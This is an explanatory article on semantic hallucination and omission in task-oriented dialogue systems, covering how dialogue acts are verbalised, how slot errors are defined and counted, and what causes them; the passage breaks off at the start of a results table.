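# Semantic hallucination in task-oriented dialogue: errors when dialogue acts are verbalised as natural language

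## How a dialogue act becomes a sentence, and how the sentence can go wrong

In task-oriented dialogue, a computer system helps a user complete a specific task, such as booking a table or finding a train. Many of these systems first represent what to tell the user as a short structured record, called a dialogue act. A component called the generator then turns the act into a sentence. Semantic hallucination occurs when the dialogue act is correct but the generator's sentence contains something the act does not support. Omission is a related error in which the sentence leaves out something the act contains. The user sees only the sentence, so a diner who reads "20:30" cannot tell that the restaurant expects the party at 19:30.

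### From the user's words to the system's reply

The classic design is a chain of components, each working on the output of the one before. Teng, Lu and colleagues (2026) express this chain in formulas in *ESAinsTOD*. Suppose a user types a request for a table for four at the restaurant Taberna on Friday at half past seven. A language-understanding component identifies the domain (restaurants), the intent (booking) and a set of slot-value pairs. A slot is a field, such as the day, and its value is what fills it, such as Friday.

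A state tracker then updates the system's running record of what the user wants:

B_t = DST(C_t, B_{t−1})

B_t is the dialogue state at turn t, B_{t−1} is the state one turn earlier, and C_t is the conversation so far, including the system's own past replies. The tracker adds, changes or deletes slots, so a user who later writes "make it five of us" changes the party size and nothing else. With the state in hand the system queries a database or calls a booking service, which returns a result E_t. A policy component chooses the next action from all of this, A_t = POL(C_t, B_t, E_t). It might ask for a missing detail, recommend a restaurant or report a completed booking. The generator comes last:

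R_t = NLG(C_t, A_t)

R_t is the reply. This final formula does not include the database result E_t, so any booking details in the reply should come from the chosen action or the earlier conversation. No later component checks the generator's output for mistakes. Because R_t becomes part of the conversation that the state tracker takes as input at the next turn, a wrong time in one reply could enter the system's record of the request.

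Chains like this are prone to what Teng and colleagues call error propagation, in which early mistakes accumulate and grow as later components build on them. Much work since about 2020 has therefore trained a single model to write out the state, the action and the reply in sequence. Teng and colleagues do this with open language models of up to seven billion parameters. Such a system still produces the dialogue act as intermediate text, at least where the training data include acts, so one can still check the reply against it.

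### Acts, slots and placeholders

A dialogue act consists of an act type and, usually, some slots with values. The act type determines the kind of response, and the slot-value pairs hold the information (Zhu, 2020, *Boosting Naturalness of Language in Task-oriented Dialogues via Adversarial Training*). The textbook survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) pairs the question "How many tickets do you need?" with the act `request(num_tickets)`, and a moviegoer's statement that they want to watch a film in Seattle with `inform(city="seattle")`. Act types vary between systems. Those in *Frames* (2017), a corpus of travel-booking conversations, include "confirm" (ask the other speaker to confirm a value), "offer" (propose a package) and "no_result" (report that the database returned nothing).

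The term "meaning representation" is used in different ways. Zhu uses it only for the slot-value pairs and treats the act type separately, whereas Juraska, Karagiannis and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Ensemble Model with Slot Alignment for Sequence-to-Sequence Natural Language Generation*, use it for the description of the whole act. The broad sense, any structured input to a generator, is more convenient because much of the research on these errors uses inputs that are not dialogue acts.

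The best-known collection of annotated task dialogues is *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018), which contains 10,438 written conversations between people playing a tourist and an information clerk. Its ontology, the list of permitted slots and values, covers seven domains, including restaurants and trains. The set of act types grew from 8 to 13 during trial annotation, and the final set has separate types for offering a booking and reporting a completed one. Almost 60% of turns carry more than one act, so a generator often has to express several acts in one reply.

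There are too many restaurant names and reference codes for any training set to contain them all. Delexicalisation gets round this by replacing values with placeholders before generation and filling them in afterwards. *Slot-consistent NLG for Task-oriented Dialogue Systems with Iterative Rectification Network* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example `inform(name=queen anne hotel, phone=4154412828)`. Without its values, the act becomes the set of `inform`, `$NAME$` and `$PHONE$`. The generator produces "the phone number for `$NAME$` is `$PHONE$`", and a simple substitution restores the hotel and the number. The generator can't get a digit of the phone number wrong because it never has to produce the digits.

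This works only when the words around a value do not depend on the value, and often they do. Juraska and colleagues point out that a pattern that yields "serves Italian food" also yields "serves fast food food", and that naive substitution can produce "a Italian restaurant". *To Plan or not to Plan?*, by Nayak, Hakkani-Tur and colleagues, describes the same problem with "seafood food". Juraska and colleagues used different placeholders for different kinds of value, such as one for cuisines that begin with a vowel. They did not use placeholders for some slots, because people express a price of "less than $20" just as naturally with "cheap". They accepted that this might lead to more incorrect wordings in exchange for more varied sentences.

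### What templates do well and badly

The oldest way to verbalise an act is a template, a handwritten sentence with gaps. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) gives an example from a football report: "$player scored for $team in the $minute minute." A booking template can have gaps for the restaurant, day, time, party size and reference, and if its author includes all five, all five will appear every time. According to the survey, templates give full control over the quality of the output, but they are laborious to write and poorly suited to applications that need varied language.

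Templates take a lot of work to write. One earlier scheme needed a separate template for every combination of domain, act and slot, more than 200 by the count in *SynthDST* (2024). Templates also produce monotonous text. *Diversifying Task-oriented Dialogue Response Generation with Prototype Guided Paraphrasing* (2020) contrasts their precision with the diversity of generators that learn from example conversations, but notes that these generators may produce unexpected responses. In *Constrained Decoding for Neural NLG from Compositional Representations in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2019), Balakrishnan, Rao and colleagues at Facebook judged neural generators inadequate for most real task-oriented systems, partly because of hallucinated content. They took as their standard the older rule-based practice of conveying "all and only the specified content".

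The labour argument has weakened since. Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, had a group of language-model agents design, write and test a rule-based generator in Python, 168 lines long on average, which then runs without any language model. The inputs were facts from a knowledge graph, such as (Chopin, birthplace, Poland), and not dialogue acts, but the job of verbalising a fixed set of facts is the same. Six specialists checked the outputs for 100 inputs:

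| Generator | Major hallucinations | Minor hallucinations | Omissions | Disfluencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written by agents | 0% | 0% | 6% | 19% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 5% | 7% | 6% | 22% |
| BART, fine-tuned | 40% | 22% | 25% | 20% |

Finding no unsupported additions in a sample of 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and an automatic judge flagged them in 2.9% of the rule-based outputs on the full test set, against 4.4% for the prompted model. Rules can also omit facts when their writer didn't foresee a combination of inputs. Unlike the prompted model's omissions, these can be traced to a specific line of code. Two software engineers fixed every omission the specialists had found, almost always within five minutes.

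### One booking, worded rightly and wrongly

A constructed example makes the possible errors easier to compare. Suppose the booking service has confirmed a table and the policy has chosen this act:

`inform_booked(name=Taberna, day=Friday, time=19:30, people=4, reference=K7Q2)`

A faithful sentence would be "Your table for four at Taberna is booked for Friday at 19:30, reference K7Q2." The sentences below all read as smoothly, or nearly so.

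| Error | Sentence | Departure from the act |
|---|---|---|
| Missing slot | "Your table for four at Taberna is booked for Friday at 19:30." | No reference |
| Added fact | "Your terrace table for four at Taberna is booked for Friday at 19:30, reference K7Q2." | No terrace in the act |
| Wrong value | "Your table for four at Taberna is booked for Friday at 20:30, reference K7Q2." | 20:30 in place of 19:30 |
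| Values attached to the wrong slots | "Your table for four at K7Q2 is booked for Friday at 19:30, reference Taberna." | Name and reference exchanged |

Anyone would notice the exchanged name and reference, because a restaurant name does not look like a booking code. Exchanges are more likely to mislead when two slots take the same kind of value. If a sentence swaps the departure station and destination in a train act, it still describes a plausible journey, but in the wrong direction. Nayak and colleagues built a restaurant dataset in which decor, service, food quality and value for money all take one of the same four ratings, from mediocre to excellent. A trained annotator inspected 50 inputs and their outputs. The model scored 0.6 for putting the right rating on the right slot when it received slots and values as a string of separate items, and 0.98 when each input unit combined a slot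 with its value. None of the inspected sentences had added an extra slot, so a check for only missing and added slots would have flagged few errors.

A sentence can express the wrong act type even when every slot and value is correct. Suppose the system has found a free table but has not booked it, and the policy has chosen `offer_booking(name=Taberna, day=Friday, time=19:30, people=4)`. A faithful sentence would be "Shall I book Taberna for four on Friday at 19:30?" A faulty one would be "I have booked Taberna for four on Friday at 19:30," which reports a booking that was never made. Checking the slots does little to catch this error. In the list of MultiWOZ actions in *DORA* (2021), the types for an offered and a completed booking can carry the same slots, including the reference number, so only the act type distinguishes an offer from a completed booking.

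Real outputs can omit facts, add them, or do both. Li and colleagues show two outputs from a hotel dataset, both for an act containing the name Pickwick Hotel and a moderate price range. One reads "this is a moderate hotel" and omits the name. The other places the hotel "in fort mason", an area that isn't in the act. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, give an example with both errors. The input contains two facts, that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is by the riverside, and the output is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The output omits the fact that Blue Spice is a pub and adds the claim that children are allowed.

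### A formal definition of slot consistency

Slot consistency is the property that a sentence expresses exactly the slots and values of its dialogue act. Li and colleagues turned it into an equation:

g(f(x)) = g(x)

Here x is the delexicalised dialogue act, a set containing an act type and some slots. The generator f outputs f(x), a sequence of words and placeholders. S is the set of all slots in the system, and the function g(z) = {t | t ∈ z; t ∈ S} keeps only the elements of z that belong to S. The equation requires the slots in the output to be the same as the slots in the input. A side condition, f(x) ≠ x, rules out a generator that meets this requirement by returning its input.

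For the Taberna booking, g(x) is the set of name, day, time, people and reference. The sentence without a reference yields four of these, so the equation fails. It also fails for a sentence with an extra placeholder for the area, because that yields six. Li and colleagues use this comparison to decide whether a draft needs another round of rewriting.

The equation covers less than the property as stated in words. "Terrace" is an ordinary word outside S, so g discards it and the sentence with the invented terrace passes. Swapped placeholders also pass, because a set has no order. The act type is not in S either, so an offer worded as a finished booking satisfies the equation. Wrong values cannot arise where the system copies them from the act into the right placeholders, but the equation does not catch wrong values that the generator writes out itself. It is a good test for missing and surplus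 slots in delexicalised output, but the other errors need other tests.

### Contradicted, unsupported or left out

Errors can also be classified by how the sentence relates to its source. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a hallucination intrinsic if the output contradicts the source, and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. In their examples, which again use the Pickwick Hotel, giving the price range as "high" when the act has "moderate" is intrinsic, while placing the hotel "in san diego" is extrinsic. In the Taberna case, 20:30 is intrinsic and the terrace is extrinsic. Exchanged values are intrinsic. The false announcement of a booking is also intrinsic, on a sensible reading, because an offer to book implies that no booking exists yet.

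How the mention of a terrace is classified depends on the source it is checked against. It cannot be verified from the dialogue act alone, but it contradicts a database entry that lists only indoor seating. Ji and colleagues also point out that extrinsic content is sometimes true and even useful, and that it is more acceptable in dialogue than in summarisation because a chat partner should be engaging as well as accurate. That reasoning suits open-ended chat much better than booking confirmations, since a diner may well choose a restaurant for its terrace.

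Omission fits neither category, because a sentence that leaves out the reference contradicts nothing and adds nothing. Authors disagree on whether to call it hallucination. Li and colleagues do, listing a neglected slot value as one of the two typical hallucination mistakes. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, includes the omission of crucial details in paraphrasing. Dušek and Kasner treat omission and hallucination as separate errors, as does *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models* (2024). *Have Your Text and Use It Too!* (2020) divides errors further, into omission, repetition, hallucination and value errors. Ji and colleagues are not quite consistent, because their definition does not cover omissions but the measure they report for task-oriented dialogue, the slot error rate, counts missing slots.

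The definition of hallucination affects the reported results. The agent-written rules that Lango and Dušek tested hallucinated in none of 100 texts, but by Li and colleagues' definition the same system hallucinated in six. Separating hallucination from omission seems the better practice, if only because they require different checks. Detecting omissions means checking that each input fact appears in the sentence, whereas detecting hallucinations means checking that the input supports each claim in the sentence. Dušek and Kasner note in a footnote that omission is an error only if the input is already the final selection of what to convey. A dialogue act normally is, but a full database record is not, because users don't want a reply that includes all of it.

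### Errors that only look like the generator's

A user can arrive at Taberna on the wrong evening even if the generator makes no mistake. If the user asks for Thursday but the state tracker records Friday, the system books Friday, the act contains Friday and the sentence repeats it faithfully. *Improving Dialogue State Tracking through Combinatorial Search for In-Context Examples* (2025) analyses mistakes of this kind in language models that track the state. With ten examples, all but one of the models missed slots more often than they invented them. With no examples, inventions were generally more common. Mistakes carried over from earlier turns clearly outnumbered new ones. The paper also calls invented slots "hallucination", although these errors occur before the dialogue act exists and not when it is verbalised.

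The database can also be wrong. If Taberna has changed its telephone number and the entry is out of date, even a perfect generator will give the old number. Ji and colleagues distinguish faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. The sentence with the old number is faithful but false. The invented detail about the terrace is unfaithful, but it could still be true if Taberna has a terrace and put the party there.

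Users cannot tell these cases apart, because each produces a confidently worded sentence. A developer with access to the logs can check for a misheard request by comparing the user's words with the dialogue state, for stale data by comparing the database entry with the restaurant itself, and for a generator error by comparing the dialogue act with the sentence.

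## How the errors are counted

Finding out which of two generators makes fewer mistakes means checking thousands of sentences against their dialogue acts, so researchers need a program to count the errors. The usual automatic scores for generated text are poor at this. BLEU, the best known, measures how many short word sequences a sentence shares with sentences that people wrote for the same input. A sentence with 20:30 in place of 19:30 differs from a correct one by a single word, so it still scores well. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), which reports on the E2E NLG Challenge, a competition for generators of restaurant descriptions, notes that such scores often reflect human judgements only weakly. Researchers who study semantic errors therefore count slots instead.

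### Two formulas

Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015), in *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, built a neural generator for a system that gives information about restaurants and hotels in San Francisco. They defined its slot error rate as

ERR = (p + q) / N

N is the number of slots in the dialogue act, p is the number missing from the sentence, and q is the number of redundant slots in it. The program works on delexicalised text, so it only has to look for each placeholder, and the formula needs no term for wrong values.

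Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, worked with sentences that contain the actual values, and their formula has a third term:

SER = (added + missing + wrong value) / slots

Suppose a generator receives the Taberna booking, which has five slots (name, day, time, people and reference), and produces "Your terrace table for four at Taberna is booked for Friday at 20:30." The number of errors found depends on who or what counts them.

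| Way of counting | Errors counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| SER, by a careful reader | Terrace added, reference missing, time wrong | 3/5 = 60% |
| SER, by a script with no slot for seating | Reference missing, time wrong | 2/5 = 40% |
| ERR, if the generator wrote "20:30" itself and not a time placeholder | Reference missing, time placeholder missing | 2/5 = 40% |

A program that looked for values but had no category for wrong ones might count the wrong time as two errors, a missing 19:30 and a redundant 20:30. It would then calculate 60% without detecting the terrace.

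Other papers use the same name for slightly different counts. Juraska and Walker (2021), in *Attention Is Indeed All You Need*, count missed, incorrect and repeated mentions, so a sentence that gives the booking reference twice contains an error. *Natural Language Generation at Scale* (2019) points out that the formula of Wen and colleagues assumes a one-to-one match between the slots in the input and those in the text. That assumption fails when the generator is supposed to leave out some of the input. The paper's alternatives compare the output with human-written reference sentences, and one of them penalises an extra slot only if it appears in none of the references. More broadly, Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, reviewed 122 studies and found that researchers measure the same quality in many different ways, often without making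 clear what they are measuring. Published error rates are comparable only if they were calculated with the same counting rules and script on the same test set.

A rate per slot also looks smaller than the corresponding rate per sentence. If each slot independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, a booking with five slots contains at least one error about 10% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096). Both formulas weight every error equally, although a wrong time can lose the diner the table while a missing booking reference may do no harm.

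### Scripts that find slots in text

To calculate SER on ordinary text, a program first has to recognise the slots in it. Dušek and colleagues used regular expressions, search patterns that can each match several wordings. A pattern for a riverside location, for instance, might accept "by the river", "near the river" and "in the riverside area". Their script lists every slot and value that the patterns find in a sentence and compares this list with the input. They tuned the patterns on 500 examples from the restaurant data of the E2E NLG Challenge.

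One input in these data describes Cotto, a riverside coffee shop with English food, prices below £20 and a low customer rating. A human-written description calls it "cheap" and "one-star", and the script correctly matched both expressions to the input. Another description has "a price range of £20". The script missed this price and counted the slot as missing. It should have counted a wrong value, because the description gives the price as £20 rather than below £20.

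Dušek and colleagues checked the script by hand on 200 human-written texts, taken from a version of the data that the script itself had cleaned, and found an error rate of 4.2% per slot. The script got at least one slot wrong in 39 of the texts. On 400 sentences from a neural generator, it made only 2 mistakes. They had expected it to do better on these, because neural generators tend to use common phrases. However, all 400 sentences described restaurants and came from versions of a single generator. A large language model with a more varied style could well produce wordings that the patterns don't cover, so the script would need to be checked again before anyone relied on it for such a model.

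Juraska and Walker spent dozens of hours on a rule-based script that finds errors in generated text for the restaurant, video game and MultiWOZ datasets. One of them and a second expert checked every error it flagged in the output of one model per dataset. The flagged errors were genuine in 100% of cases for restaurants, 97.4% for video games and 94.9% for MultiWOZ, so the script raises few false alarms. To estimate how many errors it misses, they also searched a random sample of sentences for errors of all kinds. For MultiWOZ, the script's count gave an error rate of 1.19%, and the hand count on 290 sentences gave 1.35%, plus or minus 0.91 points. The two figures agree, but the margin is so wide that the script could be missing almost half of the errors.

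### What string matching misses

Suppose the act for an overnight train is `inform(leave_at=20:10, arrive_by=08:45)` and the generated sentence is "The train leaves at 08:45 and arrives at 20:10." A search for the two values finds both, so SER is zero even though the times are swapped. A pattern that includes the neighbouring words, such as "leaves at" followed by a time, would catch this error, but the patterns would also have to cover "the 08:45 gets you there at 20:10" and many other wordings. Models do confuse these two slots in state tracking. *Dialogue Summaries as Dialogue States (DS2)* (2022), which tracks what the user wants by having a model summarise the conversation, reports that the model often fails to distinguish "arrive-by" from "leaves-at" because their values have the same format. A generator has to distinguish the same two slots.

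Yes/no slots cause a different problem. `kids_friendly=True` might be expressed as "Children are welcome", which contains neither the slot name nor the value. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that ERR cannot handle such slots, or slots for which the user has no preference. The restaurant script uses special patterns for them, but writing these becomes laborious when a system covers dozens of services. In *Schema-Guided Semantic Accuracy*, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that 28% of test cases in the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, which has 45 services, involve slots whose values need not appear word for word, and that SER can assess only 66% of the test set.

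The script also misses added facts that belong to no listed slot, such as the terrace at Taberna. Dušek and Kasner found a real case in the restaurant data, where the script missed the unsupported phrase "with full service". SER therefore tends to understate hallucination more than omission.

### Entailment in both directions

Dušek and Kasner replaced the patterns with a language-inference model. Such a model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" case). They used RoBERTa, an existing model already trained for this task, without any further training. Their method has three steps:

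1. Turn each input fact into a short sentence with a template, such as "Blue Spice is a pub."
2. To find omissions, use the generated sentence as the premise and test each fact separately as a hypothesis.
3. To find hallucinations, join all the facts into one premise and test the generated sentence as the hypothesis.

A test passes if entailment is the most probable of the three outcomes. For the Blue Spice sentence in the previous section, "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area", the model gave these probabilities:

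| Premise | Hypothesis | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated sentence | Blue Spice is a pub. | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.04 | Omission |
| Generated sentence | Blue Spice is located in the riverside. | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | Passed |
| Both facts | Generated sentence | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.11 | Hallucination |

The method gets the right answer here, but the probabilities are odd. "Neutral" would have been correct both times, because the sentence about children doesn't contradict the claim that Blue Spice is a pub, and the two facts don't rule out children. The method works as a pass-or-fail test, but these probabilities are a poor guide to whether a hallucination contradicts the input or only adds to it. The third step also produces one result for the whole sentence, without identifying the unsupported words.

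Dušek and Kasner compared several checkers with expert annotations of restaurant texts. The table shows how often each checker correctly classified a text as faulty or sound.

| Checker | Human-written texts | Generator outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Slot script of Dušek and colleagues | 88.5% | 99.5% |
| Slot script of Juraska and colleagues | 76.5% | 100% |
| Entailment, one template per slot | 70.0% | 97.8% |
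| Entailment, one template for everything | 64.0% | 83.3% |

On generator outputs, the entailment check with eight simple templates came close to matching scripts that had taken far more work. With a single universal template, "The (slot) of (restaurant) is (value)", only 36% of its alarms were genuine, compared with 84% with the specific templates. The method also had trouble with values that need interpretation. It rejected "cheap" as a wording of "less than £20" and "adult-only" as a wording of "not family-friendly", and accepted the nonsensical "high restaurant" for a high price range. But it correctly flagged "with full service", because its third step doesn't depend on a list of slots.

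Dušek and Kasner examined 100 cases from the restaurant data in which the entailment check and the slot script disagreed. They judged the entailment check right in 45 and the script right in 34. In most of the rest, both were wrong or the annotators couldn't decide. Huidrom, Dušek and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise in *Two Reproductions of a Human-Assessed Comparative Evaluation*. The original two annotators now favoured the entailment check by 48 to 36, and two new annotators favoured it by 44 to 41. Three of the four annotators' complete sets of labels favoured the entailment check, and one favoured the script by 50 to 47. The direction of the finding mostly held up, but a lead this small in 100 cases could be chance.

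Annotators agreed much less on finer judgements. Huidrom and colleagues also asked them why the checker had gone wrong, and the original labels and both repetitions matched completely in only 12% of the restaurant cases. One annotator attributed 38 of the 100 cases to overlooked hallucinations unrelated to any slot, and another attributed none. The original study had no written instructions, which probably contributed to the disagreement. Still, if experts differ this much over which invented details a checker has missed, published counts of such details deserve some caution.

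### Adapting the check to dialogue acts

A method for restaurant descriptions doesn't transfer directly to dialogue because the facts to verify are parts of a dialogue act, replies such as "What about Queens?" make sense only in context, and many more slots need templates. Chen and colleagues tried templates that other researchers had published for the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, but with these the entailment check rejected 25% of the human-written replies. They instead wrote rules that build the test sentences from the slot names and short descriptions in the dataset's schema. Writing the rules took them under 20 working hours.

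For `inform(kids_friendly=True)`, the rules produce several candidate sentences, including "Is kids friendly." and "Whether the place is kids friendly? Yes." The reference sentence is the candidate that the human-written reply in the dataset entails most strongly. A generated reply is faithful to this part of the act if it entails the reference sentence, and faithful as a whole if it does so for every part.

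If a reply fails on its own, the method adds the previous turn and the slot description to the premise and repeats the test. In one example, the user has written "I want to book a hair cut", and the act is `inform(name=Queens)`. The reference sentence is "The name of the hair stylist is Queens." Given only the reply "What about Queens?", the model predicted "neutral" with a probability of 0.9, since the reply doesn't show that Queens is a hair stylist. With the added context, it predicted "entailment" with a probability of 0.7.

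An optional validation step removes test cases that the inference model cannot judge reliably. To pass, the human-written reply must entail at least one of the candidates and must not entail any sentence built from a deliberately altered act, such as one with `kids_friendly=False`. The method could assess 97% of the test cases, compared with 66% for SER. One failure involved a flight "with a layover", which the model did not recognise as meaning "is not nonstop". In another, the act included `additional_luggage=False`, but the reply didn't mention luggage.

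One generator that Chen and colleagues trained had an SER of only 0.04%, but by the method with wider coverage, it was faithful in about 89% of test cases from domains that were not in its training data. The two methods agreed in 99.7% of cases where SER could be calculated, so almost all of the additional errors were in slots that SER skips.

Chen and colleagues compared the method with human judgement by showing three crowdworkers 200 replies that it had accepted and 200 that it had rejected. The majority verdict matched the method's in 90.0% of cases. For 25 cases that had failed validation, the match was 76%. The 90% figure should be read with care because the method had accepted about 97% of all replies but only half of those in the sample. If all 40 mismatches were false alarms, the method slightly overstates the number of errors. If they were all errors it had missed, a fifth of the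 accepted replies would be faulty and the true error rate would be many times higher.

The method can miss three kinds of error. It tests only whether the reply entails the act and omits Dušek and Kasner's test in the opposite direction, so a confirmation that mentions an invented terrace passes. The added context can also hide omissions. If the user has just asked for a table at 19:30 and the reply is "Your table is booked", the combined text may well entail that the time is 19:30. Finally, the rules build the same kind of reference sentence for all act types except requests, goodbyes and questions about what else the user needs, so an offer to book that the generator words as a completed booking would pass. Catching this error would take a separate classifier for act types.

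### Language models that mark the faulty words

A developer who wants to fix a generator needs to know which words are wrong, and an entailment check gives only a verdict. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) uses large language models to mark those words. The model receives the source data, the text, a list of error categories and detailed guidelines, and returns the faulty words, a category and a reason for each error. In the faulty Taberna sentence, it should mark "20:30" as contradictory and "terrace" as not checkable. It can't mark the missing reference because an omission leaves no words to mark, and Kasner and colleagues advise against using the method alone where omissions matter.

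Kasner and colleagues tested six models on marking errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that other language models had written from data. Crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test marked 1,200 of the same texts. Agreement between the models and the crowdworkers was measured with an F1 score, which is 1 if both mark exactly the same words with the same categories. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.23 and Llama 3.3 scored 0.18. The paper describes the agreement across its tasks as moderate, which seems generous for these scores. But the crowdworkers did not agree much with each other either, and the three strongest models mostly agreed with them at least as much as two crowdworkers agreed with each other.

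Kasner and colleagues then judged a sample of the annotations themselves, without knowing which model had produced them. They considered 49.5% of the models' annotations fully correct, and 45.3% of the crowdworkers'. These figures are not fully comparable, because the models' sample also included annotations of propaganda techniques in news articles, a harder task. The models often found a real problem but put it in the wrong category. They also flagged harmless rounding as misleading, and sometimes misread the data, for example by reporting wind speeds as missing when they were there.

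Despite these weaknesses, the method is attractive because it is cheap. Checking 1,000 texts cost $3.60 with o3-mini, one of the better models, and about $500 with crowdworkers. All six models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be more accurate. The texts averaged about 118 words. A booking confirmation with five slots should be much easier to check, though Kasner and colleagues did not test any. Because roughly half of the marks were wrong, the output is more useful for showing a developer where to look than for calculating an error rate.

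### A whole dialogue as a set of constraints

All the methods so far compare a text with its input, and most of them look at a single reply. Some systems have no dialogue act to compare with, and some errors become visible only over several turns. Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini (2026), in *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs*, treat the whole conversation as a constraint satisfaction problem. Such a problem consists of variables, a finite set of possible values for each, and rules that permit some combinations and exclude others. Here the variables are the places in the dialogue that mention a slot value or a number of search results. The possible values come from the database, and the rules follow six patterns:

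| Pattern | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | A value has the right type for its slot | An area, not a cuisine, in "a restaurant in the …" |
| C2 | Linked mentions have the same value across turns | The user asks for Italian food and the reply is about Italian food |
| C3 | Values of one slot within an utterance differ | "We have Italian, Spanish or Lebanese restaurants" |
| C4 | If the system reports no results, the database has none | "There are no Italian restaurants" |
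| C5 | If the system reports some results, the database has at least one | "We have many Italian restaurants in the centre" |
| C6 | If the system gives a number, the database has exactly that many | "There are two restaurants in the centre" |

Their example has a database of three restaurants: Taberna (Spanish, cheap), Espana (Spanish, moderately priced) and Beirut (Lebanese, cheap). The user asks for Spanish food, and the system replies that there are three Spanish restaurants. This violates C6, because there are two. The user then asks for a cheap Spanish restaurant, and the system recommends Beirut, describing it as cheap and Lebanese. The description matches the database, but the recommendation violates C2 because the user wanted Spanish food. A standard constraint solver finds the combinations of values that satisfy all the rules, and the method compares the dialogue with the closest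 one. Here it would suggest changing "three" to "two", "Lebanese" to "Spanish" and "Beirut" to "Taberna".

*Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue Consistency through Constraint Satisfaction* (Labruna and Magnini, 2024) introduced the six patterns and used them to score restaurant dialogues that a language model had filled in. In the 2026 paper, Labruna and colleagues tested the detector's accuracy on 108 MultiWOZ dialogues, half of which they made inconsistent by changing slot values at random. When GPT-4o identified the variables, the method classified 75.9% of the dialogues correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 91.6% with MultiWOZ's own annotations, so most of the mistakes came from finding the variables rather than from the rules. Checking each turn separately with the same annotations gave 79.0%, which supports checking the whole conversation.

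These figures may overstate how well the method works. Random value changes are probably easier to detect than the errors a real system makes. Labruna and colleagues also removed about 10% of the original dialogues because they were already inconsistent, and they identified these partly with the solver they were about to test. In addition, C2 requires knowing which mentions should match, because a user can switch from Spanish to Lebanese food halfway through without making the dialogue inconsistent.

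The method would be of little use for the faulty Taberna confirmation. The instructions to GPT-4o limit the variables to area, food and price, so the wrong time goes unchecked. The terrace has no variable either, and no rule requires the reply to include a reference. The method is better at catching a wrong recommendation or a false count of results, but it can't identify which component caused the error. If the policy had chosen Beirut, the generator would have expressed the policy's act faithfully, with an SER of zero, and the solver would still report an inconsistency.

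## Where the errors come from

Generators that learn from examples also learn the mistakes in them. Cleaning up the examples in the E2E NLG Challenge's restaurant data removed more than 90% of one generator's slot errors. Examples whose text doesn't match the dialogue act are the best-documented cause of errors, but not the only one. Large language models not trained on such examples still make mistakes.

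### Training texts that do not match their inputs

The E2E data consist of about 51,000 restaurant descriptions by crowdworkers, roughly eight for each distinct input. The organisers asked the workers to express every slot but did not penalise anyone who skipped one. For a fifth of the data, the workers saw pictures instead of slots and values. Pictures gave them no ready-made words to copy, so the descriptions were more varied, but they also left out more. It is hard to draw the fact that a place is a restaurant and not a pub, for instance. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* reports a hand check of 50 pairs of input and text from this dataset and from two older restaurant datasets:

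| Dataset | Complete | Content missing | Content added |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2E | 30 | 11 | 9 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 47 | 0 | 3 |
| BAGEL | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The input for the Cotto coffee shop from the previous section has seven slots, including the riverside location and a price of less than £20. Of the four descriptions that Dušek and colleagues print, one is accurate. Another places Cotto "in the city centre" and omits the price. A third, which uses "cheap" and "one-star", omits the food and the area, and the fourth gives the price as £20. During training, the generator receives the same input four times, each time with a different text as the correct answer. From these examples it can learn that the area is optional and that "city centre" is an acceptable way to express riverside.

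The training texts have an SER of 17.69% as measured by the slot script, so more than one slot in six is missing, added or wrong. The organisers hoped several descriptions per input would let generators average out such noise, but most systems in the competition still produced faulty outputs.

Other datasets have similar problems. Dušek and colleagues cite a corpus of paraphrases that Howcroft and colleagues collected in 2017 to train generators. The people who wrote the paraphrases dropped about 5% of the slot-value pairs and changed the values of about 10%. Some also added facts, and only 61% of the texts contained exactly the intended facts.

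*MultiWOZ 2.2* (Zang, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) identified 3,128 turns in the MultiWOZ dataset whose recorded dialogue state included values that the conversation had not mentioned. In one case, a user wanted a taxi to arrive by 11:00, the time of a restaurant booking, but the annotation recorded 10:45. These errors are in the state, which is produced before the dialogue act, but a single model that learns to write the state, the act and the reply in sequence also trains on them. Another 994 system turns had no act annotation, so a generator trained on them would learn to add content that its input does not contain.

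### The cleaning experiment

Dušek and colleagues tested how much of the generators' error comes from this mismatch. Correcting 42,000 training texts would have meant rewriting them by hand, so the researchers changed the inputs instead. They used their slot script to rebuild each input to match its text. For example, the script left out the area if the text didn't mention it, and placed Cotto in the city centre if the text did. They also removed training examples that overlapped with the test set, which left 33,525 texts. The number of distinct inputs rose from 4,862 to 8,362 because many descriptions that had shared an input now had different ones.

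They then trained two generators on the original and the cleaned data. TGen writes a sentence word by word from a list of slots and values, and usually uses a reranker to pick the best match from several candidate sentences. SC-LSTM uses a learned gate to control which slots it expresses as it writes. The table gives SER on the original test set, averaged over five training runs with different random starting values. The "ideal" reranker used the slot script itself to choose among candidates.

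| Generator | Trained on original data | Trained on cleaned data |
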